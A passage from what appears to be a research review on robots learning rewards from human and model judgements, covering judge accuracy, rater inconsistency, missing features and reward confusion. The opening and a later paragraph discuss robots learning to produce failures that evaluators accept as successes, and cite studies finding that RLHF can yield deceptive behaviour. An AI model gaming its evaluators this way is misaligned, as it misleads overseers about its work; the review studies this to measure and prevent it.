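They also mention combining easy, partial observations with a few laborious, complete ones. Suppose the evaluator lifts the mat after a fraction f of the attempts, chosen at random so that the robot can't prepare for it. The covering robot's average falls to 0.9(1 − f), and the scrubbing robot's rises to 0.54 + 0.06f. If training simply pools the scores, covering scores higher until the evaluator checks 37.5% of the tables. An algorithm that tracks which tables the evaluator checked needs far fewer checks, because the checks show directly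 that y = 0. Combining inspection with modelling therefore works better than using either alone.

### How often do judges get it wrong?

Vision-language models increasingly do this judging in place of people, and their answers can become the reward a robot learns from. Navasardyan and colleagues gave 13 such models 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public collections and asked whether each had succeeded. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes and the share of failures a model recognises, so guessing scores 50%. The best model scored 77%. On assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether two parts have made contact, none scored above 60%. Five of the models were trained further to spot robot failures, and all five did worse than the models they were built from, some slightly and others clearly.

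Newer models do better on some videos. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra with four frames per attempt. The model scored 93% on one type of robot arm but 78% on a varied set of robots from other laboratories. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92% and 74% on the same two sets. Chen had trained neither model on either set, so the second set was probably harder to judge or less reliably labelled.

Better judging procedures can help too. In *PROVE* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model used the instruction, the starting scene and a generated picture of the goal to write down the conditions for success before it saw the outcome. It then checked each condition against the last second of video from three cameras. The model agreed with human labels on 96.8% of 6,500 attempts in simulated kitchens, compared with 86.1% for GPT-6.1 Sol without this procedure.

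The simulator's checks matched people's judgments only 69.1% of the time, even though the checks had access to the exact positions of objects. One check accepted a mug lying on its side because the mug was close enough to the coffee dispenser. The necessary information was available, but the check's rule was incomplete, as the engineers' reward functions often were.

Failures that an evaluator accepts as successes matter most here, because a robot can learn to produce them. Two studies suggest that models tend to judge attempts successful. *VLAW* (2026) reports that a model asked for a yes or no was too optimistic, and that counting an attempt as a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 80% greatly reduced false successes. Navasardyan and colleagues found that when the evidence in a video was ambiguous, a model tended to decide that the attempt had succeeded. They caution,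 however, that their account of this bias comes from informal reading of one model's reasoning. Two of the models in *FailBench* had the opposite bias and called almost everything a failure.

There is less evidence about people. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a model giving full marks to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it in the air above, and considers such mistakes easy for humans to catch. Lyu and colleagues treat human labels as correct, so their results can't show how often people are wrong. The most informative figure comes from Chen, who had one person label 200 videos from public robot datasets. That person marked 65, about a third, as unclear.

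Chen left those 65 videos out of the accuracy scores, and Navasardyan and colleagues replaced ambiguous examples when they found them. This is sensible for comparing models, but it means the published scores mostly describe videos in which the outcome is visible. A person who has to choose between two clips usually can't answer "unclear", and the theory predicts that training will favour attempts whose failure is hard to see.

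Lang and colleagues cite two 2024 studies of language models as detailed evidence that training on human feedback can produce deceptive behaviour when evaluators have limited information or time. One is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), by Wen and colleagues, and the other is by Denison and colleagues.

### Measuring the effect of training

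An evaluator's error rate on a fixed set of videos can't show whether a robot will learn to exploit those errors. An imperfect evaluator can still be useful. Lyu and colleagues trained robot policies with a faster, less accurate version of PROVE, and these beat policies trained on the simulator's checks by 4.6 percentage points. Chen warns that a robot could exploit mistakes in RoboJev's scores, but has not yet trained a robot on those scores.

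To measure the problem, researchers could train real robots on ordinary household tasks using judgements based on one camera view, on three camera views, or on physical inspection of the result by people. They would separately check the true outcome of every attempt, by lifting the mat or pulling on the peg, and keep those results out of the training. People and vision-language models would judge the same attempts, and the researchers would track what share of the failures the judges accept as training proceeds.

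A rise in the share of failures that camera judges accept wouldn't prove that the robot had learned to look successful, because training may remove the obvious failures first and leave the subtle ones. The researchers should therefore also show the judges videos of robots trained using physical inspection. If the judges accept a larger share of failures from the robots trained on video, the difference is due to training on what the camera could see. The tasks should be a random sample of what people would ask a household robot to do, since choosing tasks where the camera is likely to miss failures would exaggerate the effect.

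## Inconsistent judgements and what causes them

People also contradict themselves about behaviour they can see clearly. Someone may choose path B, the detour around the laptop, on Monday and path A on Tuesday. The noisily rational model treats every such change as random and describes the randomness with one number, β. But these changes have at least three possible causes, and a robot should respond differently to each.

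A *slip* is a random mistake, such as clicking on the wrong video. A *systematic bias* pushes a person's answers in the same direction every time, such as toward whichever video is on the right. A consistent person can also seem inconsistent because the robot lacks a feature. For example, someone may want the long path when there is a laptop and the short path when there isn't. A robot without the laptop feature can't distinguish the two situations, so the person seems undecided about long paths.

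| Cause | Repeat the question | Swap the videos | Take the laptop away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | Answer sometimes changes | Answer sometimes changes | Answer sometimes changes |
| Habit of picking the right-hand video | Same path | Other path | Same path |
| Robot lacks the laptop feature | Same path | Same path | Other path |

Repeating a question helps only with slips. If a person picks the path they prefer 89% of the time and their slips are independent, the majority of three answers is right 97% of the time. If the person always picks the video on the right, three answers are no better than one. The other tests in the table depend on varying the right thing, and a robot with no feature for the laptop has no basis for choosing to remove it.

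### Ninety people rate a robot pressing a button

In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) measured how often people agree with their own earlier ratings. They recruited 90 online workers to watch 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to reach and press a button. Half of the workers rated each clip good or bad, and the other half rated it from 0 to 10. The last 100 clips repeated the first 100. The researchers didn't tell the workers this, and three robotics experts who tried the study beforehand hadn't noticed it. The researchers chose an easy task so that confusion about the goal wouldn't add to the inconsistency.

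The table compares the results with what we would expect from people clicking at random.

| | Same rating both times | Random clicking |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0 to 10, exact match | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0 to 10, within one point | 58.2% | 26% |
| 0 to 10, within two points | 77.7% | 40% |

People rarely gave the same number twice, but they usually came close. Once ratings within two points counted as agreement, the two groups did not differ significantly. (The random figures assume that people use the whole scale evenly. Someone who gives mostly sevens and eights will agree with themselves more often by chance.)

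Part of the inconsistency came from workers' standards drifting over half an hour. Among the 45 who rated clips good or bad, 33 changed their share of "good" ratings by more than five percentage points between the two halves, with 23 becoming more generous and 10 stricter. If each worker had a fixed opinion of every clip and slipped at random, 76.3% agreement would mean a slip on about 14% of clips. Those slips should largely cancel out over 100 clips, so they alone would cause a change that large in about a dozen workers.

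Workers also differed from each other. On average, a worker using the 0–10 scale had a significantly different distribution of ratings from 84% of the others in the group, compared with 58% for good-or-bad ratings. Workers may still have agreed about which movements were good, because comparing distributions would separate a strict worker from a generous one even if both ranked every clip in the same order.

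Yu and colleagues developed a method called STEADY to correct for these personal scales. It sorts each person's ratings into a high group and a low group, placing each new rating where it keeps the groups furthest apart. The robot treats high ratings as praise and low ones as criticism, and gives more weight to ratings that clearly belong to their group. A six from someone who usually gives nines therefore counts as criticism.

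The researchers trained a separate robot policy on each person's ratings and ran each one ten times on the real arm. Scores could range from −50 to 14. Policies trained with STEADY scored on average 4.2 points higher than those trained on good-or-bad ratings and 5.1 points higher than those trained on the unprocessed numbers. The numbers were therefore no better than good-or-bad ratings until the researchers rescaled them. People took no longer to give a number than to give a good-or-bad rating.

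People can disagree more about a whole household task than about one movement towards a button. They may notice different qualities, as the variety of labels in Torne and colleagues' toast task suggests. They may also be unable to see the outcome, as often happened with Chen's labeller, and rescaling can't correct for either problem.

### Mistakes that repeat

Rescaling also can't correct a mistake that someone makes every time. In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (2020), Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz argued that errors in feedback often depend on what the robot is doing. A teacher who doesn't know how far a robot arm's joints can bend may give good advice in most positions but praise movements that take the arm past its limits.

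Their method, REPaIR, checks feedback against the total reward at the end of each attempt. For praise of action a in state s, it calculates a level of trust:

$$t = \frac{R_{\max}(s,a) - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}}$$

R_max(s, a) is the total reward of the best attempt that included the action, and R_low and R_high are the lowest and highest of these values across all actions. For criticism, the trust is 1 − t. Suppose the values range from −10 to 90. If the best attempt that included the praised action scored −10, the trust is 0, and the robot treats the praise as criticism. If it scored 85, the trust is 0.95, and the robot would normally accept the praise. The robot ignores feedback with middling trust.

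Kessler Faulkner and colleagues simulated teachers at six levels of accuracy, from right in none of the states to right in all of them. They added REPaIR to three learning algorithms, each with a setting for how much to trust the teacher. For one algorithm, REPaIR did at least as well at all six levels as most of the settings a designer might have guessed. For each of the other two, it did so at five of the six levels.

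However, REPaIR needs a reward that is already correct. A robot that grasps cups can get one from its gripper, which closes completely if it has missed the cup. No sensor can measure whether a coffee robot passed too close to the laptop for its owner's liking, so the robot would have to check the person's feedback against the reward it is trying to learn from that feedback.

### Two wrong conclusions from the same answers

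The person who picks path B nine times in ten to protect the laptop may be teaching a robot that has features only for length and tilt. In those features, the paths differ only in length, and B is 0.3 longer. To the robot, the nine choices of B look like mistakes, and the one choice of A, which was a slip, looks correct.

Suppose the robot's weights are fixed, with −1 on length, so that it can adjust only β. The model then gives

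$$P(\text{B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{0.3\beta}}$$

This is at most 50% for any β that isn't negative, so the best fit is β = 0. The robot treats the person's choices as random and ignores them. But someone choosing at random has only about a 1% chance of picking B at least nine times out of ten. The person is reliably wrong by the robot's standards, which is reason to suspect that those standards are incomplete.

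Now suppose that β is 1 and the robot can change the weight on length. To match the person's choices, 0.3θ must equal ln 9, so θ = +7.3. The model now predicts those choices perfectly, so its predictions give no sign of a mistake. But the robot will make detours across empty tables, a new harm that the robot that learned nothing doesn't cause.

### Holding back when nothing fits

Noise and a missing feature both make a person's behaviour look poor under the robot's reward function. Bobu and colleagues use this to decide how much a robot should learn. Instead of fixing β, their robot estimates it together with the weights for each new situation:

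$$P(\theta, \beta \mid \tau) \propto P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta)\, P(\theta, \beta)$$

They call β the robot's *situational confidence*. They give every list of weights the same overall size so that values of β are comparable. If β is low for every list of weights, no known feature explains what the person did. The robot can then stop and ask, or discard the input and carry on. It could also request a feature trace, as Bobu later proposed.

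In the two-path example, length is the only feature that matters to the choice, so its weight is either −1 or +1. The table shows how probable the ten answers are under each combination of weight and β.

| β | Person dislikes length (−1) | Person likes length (+1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.29% |
| 3 | 0.001% | 1.3% |
| 10 | about 0% | 3.1% |

If the robot considers only the first column, its confidence falls to the lowest available value and it holds back. If it also considers the second, it becomes confident that the person likes long paths. Situational confidence therefore protects the laptop only if the robot can rule out in advance that the person likes long paths. In their tests with demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues restricted the weights to penalties, partly to suit their planning software.

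A push needs a quicker calculation, because the robot has to respond while it is moving. The robot works out the smallest push u* that would have changed its known features by the same amount as the actual push u, and estimates

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2)}$$

where k is the number of directions in which the arm can be pushed and λ is the cost of effort. For example, suppose someone pushes with a strength of 5. If a push of 4.9 would have lowered the cup just as far, they were probably trying to lower it. If a push of 2 would have been enough, most of their effort went into something else, and the estimate of β is about 21 times lower. The robot uses this estimate to work out the probability that a known feature explains the push, then shrinks its usual update accordingly.

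Twelve people tested this on a real robot arm. In two tasks the robot had the feature they were asked to correct, and in the other two it didn't. When the feature was missing, estimating β left the robot's behaviour significantly closer to the intended behaviour than a fixed β did. When the robot had the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly, so estimating β did not noticeably slow learning. Participants also reported less need to undo unwanted changes.

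### Mistaking one cause for another

Another 12 people showed the robot how to move a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for efficiency, distance to the table and closeness to a laptop. When the participants tried to avoid the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right weights, but the other two did not. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, its confidence was low, as intended.

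The researchers then changed the starting position. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body now happened to avoid the laptop too, so the robot inferred with high confidence that these people cared about the laptop. This is the same mistake as inferring a liking for long paths, because in both cases a known feature happened to vary with the missing one.

The opposite mistake happened when participants had to keep the cup close to the table. The robot added up the distance to the table over the whole movement, so the best path was to drop straight down and then slide across. Most people lowered the cup gradually instead. The robot had the right feature but treated their natural movements as noise, and it needed all 12 demonstrations together to identify what they wanted.

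More varied demonstrations help with both mistakes, since a wrong explanation is unlikely to fit every scene. But Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a more flexible robot will have more trouble noticing a gap, because it can nearly always find some reward function that fits. They also say that low confidence could mean either that the robot lacks a feature or that it has the wrong model of how people make choices. For example, someone who habitually picks the video on the right would also lower the robot's confidence, and more feature traces wouldn't fix that.

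### Why behaviour can't separate preferences from biases

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that unlimited data would not solve this problem. Even with a full description of what the person would do in every situation, a robot could not separate the person's reward function from their planner, which includes their biases.

The proof is that the robot can pair any reward function with a planner that ignores rewards and produces the person's behaviour.

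Scientists normally prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and the planner. Any such program also determines the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Several absurd explanations are close to that short because they add only a line or two to the behaviour program. The table applies them to the person who protects the laptop.

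| What the person wants | How they choose | What a helpful robot would do |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee kept away from the laptop | Usually well | Protect the laptop |
| Coffee close to the laptop | Usually as badly as possible | Carry the coffee over the laptop |
| Nothing | Out of habit | Anything |
| To make exactly the movements they make | Perfectly | Copy the person |

All four rows predict the same behaviour everywhere, so watching the person in new situations can't rule any of them out. The second row is about as simple as the first, since it only reverses the reward and the planner.

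The first row is probably longer than the last two, because a realistic account of someone's biases takes a lot of detail. For instance, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for something, and a full account would have to specify how strong the effect is and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this step but don't prove it. Their measure of simplicity also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. But the language would have to be odd, and choosing it for that reason would be another way of adding the missing assumption.

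### Which assumptions would be enough?

The argument rules out learning preferences from behaviour and simplicity alone, but learning them might still be possible with a few reasonable assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is no reason for despair. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgements often agree. Since the argument also applies to human observers, people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone.

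Some of these assumptions are modest. For example, assuming that people do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the second row of the table. Ghosal and colleagues recommend another approach, which is to give people a known goal and measure the mistakes they make in pursuing it. This gives direct evidence about the planner, but the robot must assume that people make the same kinds of mistakes when pursuing their own goals.

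People also don't always agree on what is reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which people disagreed about which gamble it was rational to choose, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A designer who decides what counts as a bias is therefore partly deciding what the person wants.

### How far small errors spread

No set of assumptions about people will be exactly right, so it matters how much damage small errors in them do. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one.

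The discouraging result is that an arbitrarily small error in the robot's model of a person can lead to a very large error in the reward it infers. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, one can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but is unusually likely to take the precise actions that the robot observed. The robot misinterprets those actions, and its reward weights end up far from the true ones. Real people are unlikely to have biases that match a particular dataset so closely.

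The encouraging result excludes such people by requiring behaviour to respond smoothly to the reward. Roughly, raising the reward for chocolate must never make someone switch from chocolate to vanilla. Then

$$E\big[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

where θ* is the list of true weights and θ̃ the list the robot infers. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the person's actual behaviour and is zero for a perfect model. The constant c is larger when a change in the weights has a clearer effect on behaviour.

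The bound on the squared error is proportional to D, so a designer has to make D four times smaller to halve the guaranteed distance from the true weights. The bound can also be loose. For the laptop weight in a choice between A and B, c is at most 0.6² × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.03, when the person picks B 90% of the time. The bound then multiplies D by more than 60. Someone who nearly always picks B would still do so if the laptop mattered a little more or less to them, so a designer can learn little about the exact weight from their choices.

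Hong and colleagues also bound D for particular biases, such as caring too much about immediate rewards. Suppose a person has five possible actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, but the robot assumes a discount factor of 0.95. The bound on D is then 100. That bound is useless here, because even a model in which the person chooses actions at random has a D of at most ln 5, or about 1.6.

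Their experiments are more reassuring than these numbers. In simulated grid worlds and a game about landing a spacecraft, small errors in the model of the human led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also collected landings from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The robot had to infer where the landing pad was, and its estimate steadily improved as the researchers moved its model from a near-perfect pilot towards one trained to imitate these people.

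The experiments had to infer only one unknown number, though, and the researchers could steadily improve the model because they already had the simulated human behaviour it should match. A designer who doesn't know a user's biases can't tell which changes improve the model. The proof also assumes that the right model would identify a single true reward, which leaves out the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate measure. It further assumes that some list of weights is correct, but no list is correct for a robot that has no feature for the laptop.

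The two papers are compatible. Hong and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, a nearly correct model of a person leads to a nearly correct reward. Armstrong and Mindermann show that behaviour alone can't confirm that a model is nearly correct, even when it predicts everything the person does.

### Comparing models that predict equally well

Whether this matters in practice depends on how much plausible models disagree. Researchers could collect choices and corrections from people using a robot at home, then fit several models with different assumptions about slips, biases and missing features. They would keep the models that predict new choices about equally well and train a robot on the reward inferred by each model. People would then live with each robot for a week without knowing which model it used.

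If people were about equally satisfied with all the robots, modest assumptions would be enough for such tasks, and designers could focus on improving prediction. If satisfaction varied widely, better prediction wouldn't tell designers which model to use. The researchers should include models with a known feature removed, to check whether low situational confidence identifies those models before people experience the consequences.

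Even this experiment would rely on the assumption that people's verdict after a week is a better guide to what they want than their choices at the start. Most users would probably accept that, but Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to the verdict too, since it is also behaviour.

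## Whether judgements hold where the robot is used

People rarely judge a robot in the place where it will work. They watch clips on a screen or sit in a simulator, and the robot might then carry coffee through a kitchen they never saw. Their judgements can fail to carry over in two ways. They might have answered differently in the kitchen, because the conditions of judging affect what people say. Or they might have given the same answers, but the robot learned something from those answers that was true only of the scenes they saw. More realistic viewing conditions would help with the first problem but not the second.

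### Judging from the passenger seat

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, had 15 students drive a 9.6-mile track in a simulator, with 14 tasks such as changing lanes when the car in front slowed down. In a later session, the students rode as passengers through six of those tasks, each driven in four styles: their own, another participant's, and an aggressive and a defensive style that the researchers had recorded. The students rated each style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. They didn't know that one of the drives was theirs, and the researchers changed the scenery and the order of the tasks to disguise it.

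The researchers measured how defensive each driving style was from features such as the distance to the car in front and the speed in turns. Participants tended to prefer a style significantly more defensive than their own. The style they preferred correlated strongly with the one they believed was theirs, but that belief had little relation to how they actually drove.

Basu and colleagues had expected a difference because riding in a car is not the same as driving it. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that people don't know how they drive. Someone who thinks of themselves as careful might want a careful car whether driving or riding. The study can't separate the two explanations, and participants may also have decided that whichever style they liked must be their own.

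*Lessons in Cooperation* (2024) studied 16 young adults in a driving simulator and acknowledges that simulators lack the physical and psychological feedback of real driving. The simulator was a projection screen with a steering wheel and pedals on a table, so nobody felt the car brake. Real feedback could make people want an even more defensive car, or make them impatient with one. In *Want a Ride?*, a field experiment by Del Re, Sauer and colleagues (2024), 12 people did other tasks while riding in an autonomous car. Their attitudes to autonomous driving had no detectable effect on their interventions or on where they looked, and the researchers warn that studies without field tests might be unreliable. Twelve people are too few to rule out an effect, but the warning applies to most studies in this area.

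### Beliefs about what the robot can do

A person's answer may also depend on how capable they think the robot is. The regret model compares a robot's behaviour with the best it could have done. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that people compare it with what they believe the robot will manage:

$$P(\sigma_1 \text{ over } \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{\beta A_b(\sigma_1)}}{e^{\beta A_b(\sigma_1)} + e^{\beta A_b(\sigma_2)}}$$

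Here A_b(σ) is the total of how much better or worse each action in a segment σ is than what the person expects the robot to do, assuming the robot behaves as they expect after that action.

Suppose a shortcut behind the laptop saves time worth 2 points, and a spill loses 10 points. The shortcut is worth taking if the robot spills on fewer than 20% of trips. Someone who thinks the robot never spills will choose the shortcut. If it actually spills on 30% of trips, that choice loses an average of 1 point per trip. Someone who expects spills on 30% of trips, when the robot spills on only 5%, will reject the shortcut and miss out on an average of 1.5 points per trip.

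To test whether such beliefs affect real choices, the researchers recruited people online and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group watched a simulated car drive safely and overtake a slower one. Another watched it drift across lanes and crash. The third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, each pair showing a faster drive that left less room for error and a slower, more cautious one. After attention checks and balancing the groups, 138 of the 259 participants remained, 46 in each group, and the analysis used only the answers they were extremely confident about.

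People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect size was 0.31, which Dandekar and colleagues call small. If we pick one person from each group, the chance that the one who saw the crash is more cautious is 31 percentage points higher than the chance that the other is. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. Participants' written comments suggest that the videos changed their opinion of the car, but a crash might also make people more cautious about driving in general. A fourth group that watched a crash involving a different car would help to separate these effects.

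The best belief for an evaluator to hold, by the paper's definition, is one that leads to the best robot after training. If feedback is unlimited and free of mistakes, and the robot can learn any behaviour, people should judge it as though it will act perfectly. Otherwise they should judge it against the best it can achieve. Under strict conditions, including comparisons of single steps and no slips, the paper bounds the damage from misjudging one action:

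$$J \ge J^* - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

J is the average reward the robot earns, J* is what it would earn if the evaluator held the best belief, and δ is the error in the evaluator's estimate of the action's value. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, an error of 1 can put J at most 10 below J*.

The researchers also simulated a robot crossing a grid past a cliff. The robot sometimes acted at random, and simulated evaluators made an assumption about how often. The table shows the average reward after training.

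| Evaluator expects random actions | Robot: 0% | Robot: 10% | Robot: 30% | Robot: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of the time | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief was best in three of the four columns. Expecting a flawless robot to act at random half the time lost 4.45 points, while expecting the clumsiest robot to be flawless lost only 1.09. If the cliff were deadlier, the second mistake could become the worse one.

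Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling evaluators about the robot's known limits, or showing them its latest behaviour between rounds of training. Evaluators need a forecast of how the robot will behave after training, and neither method quite provides that.

### Who passes the correction on

People may correct a household robot through an intermediary. *Pack It My Way* (Kotapati, Gao and Lin, September 2026) compared two kinds, a human expert and a voice agent. Twelve participants corrected where a robot arm placed an object in a container. They either talked to the expert, who steered the arm remotely, or gave a single spoken instruction to the voice agent, which matched it to a fixed set of commands. Each participant used both intermediaries in three tasks: protecting a fragile object, packing tightly or loosely, and grouping related objects.

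Participants used significantly fewer words with the voice agent than with the expert for protection (p = 0.03) and grouping (p < 0.01), but not for tightness. On a scale from 0 to 1, quality with the two was equivalent to within 0.1 for tightness and grouping, but the study couldn't establish this for protection. Eight of the 12 participants found the two equally easy to use. Five considered the expert more reliable, three the voice agent, and four saw no difference.

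The study can't show whether people say less to a machine, because participants in the voice condition had a card listing the accepted commands and could give only one instruction, whereas with the expert they could keep talking until they were satisfied. A fairer test would have the expert follow the same card, or let the agent hold a conversation.

The researchers then rearranged the other objects, and the robot applied each correction to the new layout. Grouping quality fell significantly for corrections made through the voice agent. The system stored a correction as a distance and direction from a reference object, such as 5 cm to its right. If that spot is 15 cm from an unrelated object, the grouping score is 15/(5 + 15) = 0.75. If the rearrangement leaves the unrelated object only 5 cm away, the score drops to 0.5, although the robot has done what the person asked. The system stored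 the expert's corrections in the same form, but their grouping quality did not fall significantly, so the format may not fully explain the drop.

### When the laptop moves

A robot that learns from preferences can make a similar mistake. Suppose the laptop stands on the right in every training scene. Two paths are alike except in their closeness to the laptop, which is 0.2 for the left path and 0.8 for the right. The robot considers two explanations for the person's answers, a weight of −4 on closeness and a bonus of 2.4 for keeping left. The table shows which path each explanation predicts the person will choose, with β = 1.

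| | "Avoid the laptop" | "Keep left" |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop on the right | Left path, 92% | Left path, 92% |
| Laptop on the left | Right path, 92% | Left path, 92% |

While the laptop stays on the right, each answer is equally likely under both explanations, so the robot can't tell them apart however many answers it gets. It might also attribute the answers partly to each, with −2 for closeness and a bonus of 1.2 for keeping left. That fits the answers equally well, but once the laptop moves to the left, both paths score −0.4 and the robot is as likely to pass close to the laptop as to avoid it.

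One question with the laptop on the left would provide 0.59 bits of information, and if the person chose the right-hand path, the robot's confidence in "avoid the laptop" would rise from 50% to 92%. But someone has to think of moving the laptop to ask that question. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of error reward confusion and compares it to a mistake in the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right and agents can learn to run to the right instead of getting the coin.

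### High accuracy, poor behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that reward learning can fail badly even with plentiful data. They trained neural networks to learn a reward from 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch. They used the task's true reward to judge each comparison, so the judgements contained no mistakes. They then used reinforcement learning to train one robot on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

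| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored these poor policies higher than the good ones, so the fault was in the rewards rather than in the search for a policy. In the feeding task, nearly every training example showed the spoon in front of the person's face. The network learned to reward a lower signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, when it should have used the distance. Both measures fall as the spoon approaches the mouth, but the signed difference keeps falling once the spoon passes it, so the robot earned more reward by moving the spoon behind the person's head.

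New comparisons didn't expose this error because they came from the same kinds of attempt as the training data. Reinforcement learning exposed it because it searches for whatever scores highest, including behaviour that no evaluator has seen. Further tests added simulated mistakes to the answers. With two kinds of mistake, accuracy was at least as high as with perfect answers, but the robot behaved far worse.

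Removing irrelevant inputs greatly improved reaching, where the network had learned to reward spinning fast. Merker and colleagues' informed prior has a similar aim. Neither method would have fixed the feeding task, because the spoon's position matters there and the network had used it wrongly. Scratching improved greatly when the researchers supplied a ready-made feature for whether the robot had scratched the itch, which supports teaching features before the task. Penalising the robot for leaving the situations in its training data made performance worse.

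The study used three simulated tasks and no human evaluators, so it doesn't establish how common the problem is in practice. But it shows that the usual check on a reward model, its accuracy on held-out comparisons, is not enough to rely on.

### Asking for the reason

If the person had said "because it stays away from the laptop", the robot would have had grounds to ignore the side of the table. In March 2026, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, proposed a method called ReCouPLe that learns from such reasons. A pretrained language model turns the reason into a list of numbers ψ, which acts as a direction in space. A second network turns each trajectory into a list φ(τ) of the same length. The method splits this list into a part along the reason's direction and a remainder:

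$$\phi_{\parallel}(\tau) = \frac{\phi(\tau)\cdot\psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp}(\tau) = \phi(\tau) - \phi_{\parallel}(\tau)$$

Each part contributes its own share of the reward, r∥ and r⊥. In the stricter of the method's two versions, the main terms of the training loss are

$$L = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_\parallel(\text{chosen}) - r_\parallel(\text{rejected}))}} + \lambda\,\big(r_\perp(\text{chosen}) - r_\perp(\text{rejected})\big)^2$$

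The first term makes the part connected with the reason account for the choice. The second pushes the rest to be equal for both trajectories, so that it can't also account for the choice. Peng and colleagues' earlier method also uses what people say about their choices, but it needs a list of named features, while this one accepts free text.

A reason alone can't solve the problem if the scenes never vary. If the laptop is always on the right, the network could place "left" along the direction for "away from the laptop" and satisfy both terms. The researchers avoided this in their tests by training on several tasks at once. In the main test, a simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in some tasks and always blue in others, but the reason given was always that it was larger. The researchers then swapped the colours.

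The table shows how often the learned reward preferred the correct trajectory after a swap. Both columns come from training on several tasks together. The last two rows are from another test, in which the misleading cue was the background colour.

| Test | Preferences only | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Picking, from object positions (two tasks) | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| Placing, from object positions (two tasks) | 82.0% | 94.0% |
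| Pulling, from object positions (four tasks) | 90.7% | 86.0% |
| Picking, from images (two tasks) | 16.7% | 70.7% |
| Pulling, from images (four tasks) | 58.7% | 98.0% |
| Pushing, new background | 36.7% | 71.3% |
| Pushing past a wall, new background | 22.7% | 76.0% |

Scores below 50% mean that the reward usually preferred the wrong trajectory. Reasons didn't help in every test, and they helped most with images, where colour is an easy cue to learn. Without the second term of the loss, average accuracy in the two-task setting using object positions fell from 87% to 73%. Much of the benefit therefore came from stopping the remainder from explaining the choice. When only a quarter of the comparisons had a reason, accuracy on picking was still 78%.

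A program, not people, generated these reasons, and in the cube test they were always true. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or costly to collect and that they tested only in simulation. People's reasons can also be sincere but wrong. For example, participants in the driving study might well have said, mistakenly, that they chose a car because it drove as they do.

### Learning from bad behaviour

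A robot can have problems even in a familiar scene if it behaves in ways that its training data didn't include. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that reward models for robots overrate bad behaviour because their training data contains too little of it. Most public datasets are made for imitation learning, so the people who compile them keep expert demonstrations and discard failures.

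A safety filter on the robot would leave the same gap, although the paper doesn't test one. Suppose the filter blocks every path with a closeness to the laptop above 0.2, and people compare two paths at 0.1 and 0.2. Someone with a laptop weight of −4 chooses the 0.1 path 60% of the time, and someone with a weight of −0.4 chooses it 51% of the time, so the robot would need many answers to tell them apart. If it could also show a path straight over the laptop, with a closeness of 1.5, the first person would choose the 0.2 path over it 99% of the time and the second 63%. If the robot used a neural network, the filtered answers also wouldn't determine how the network scores the blocked paths.

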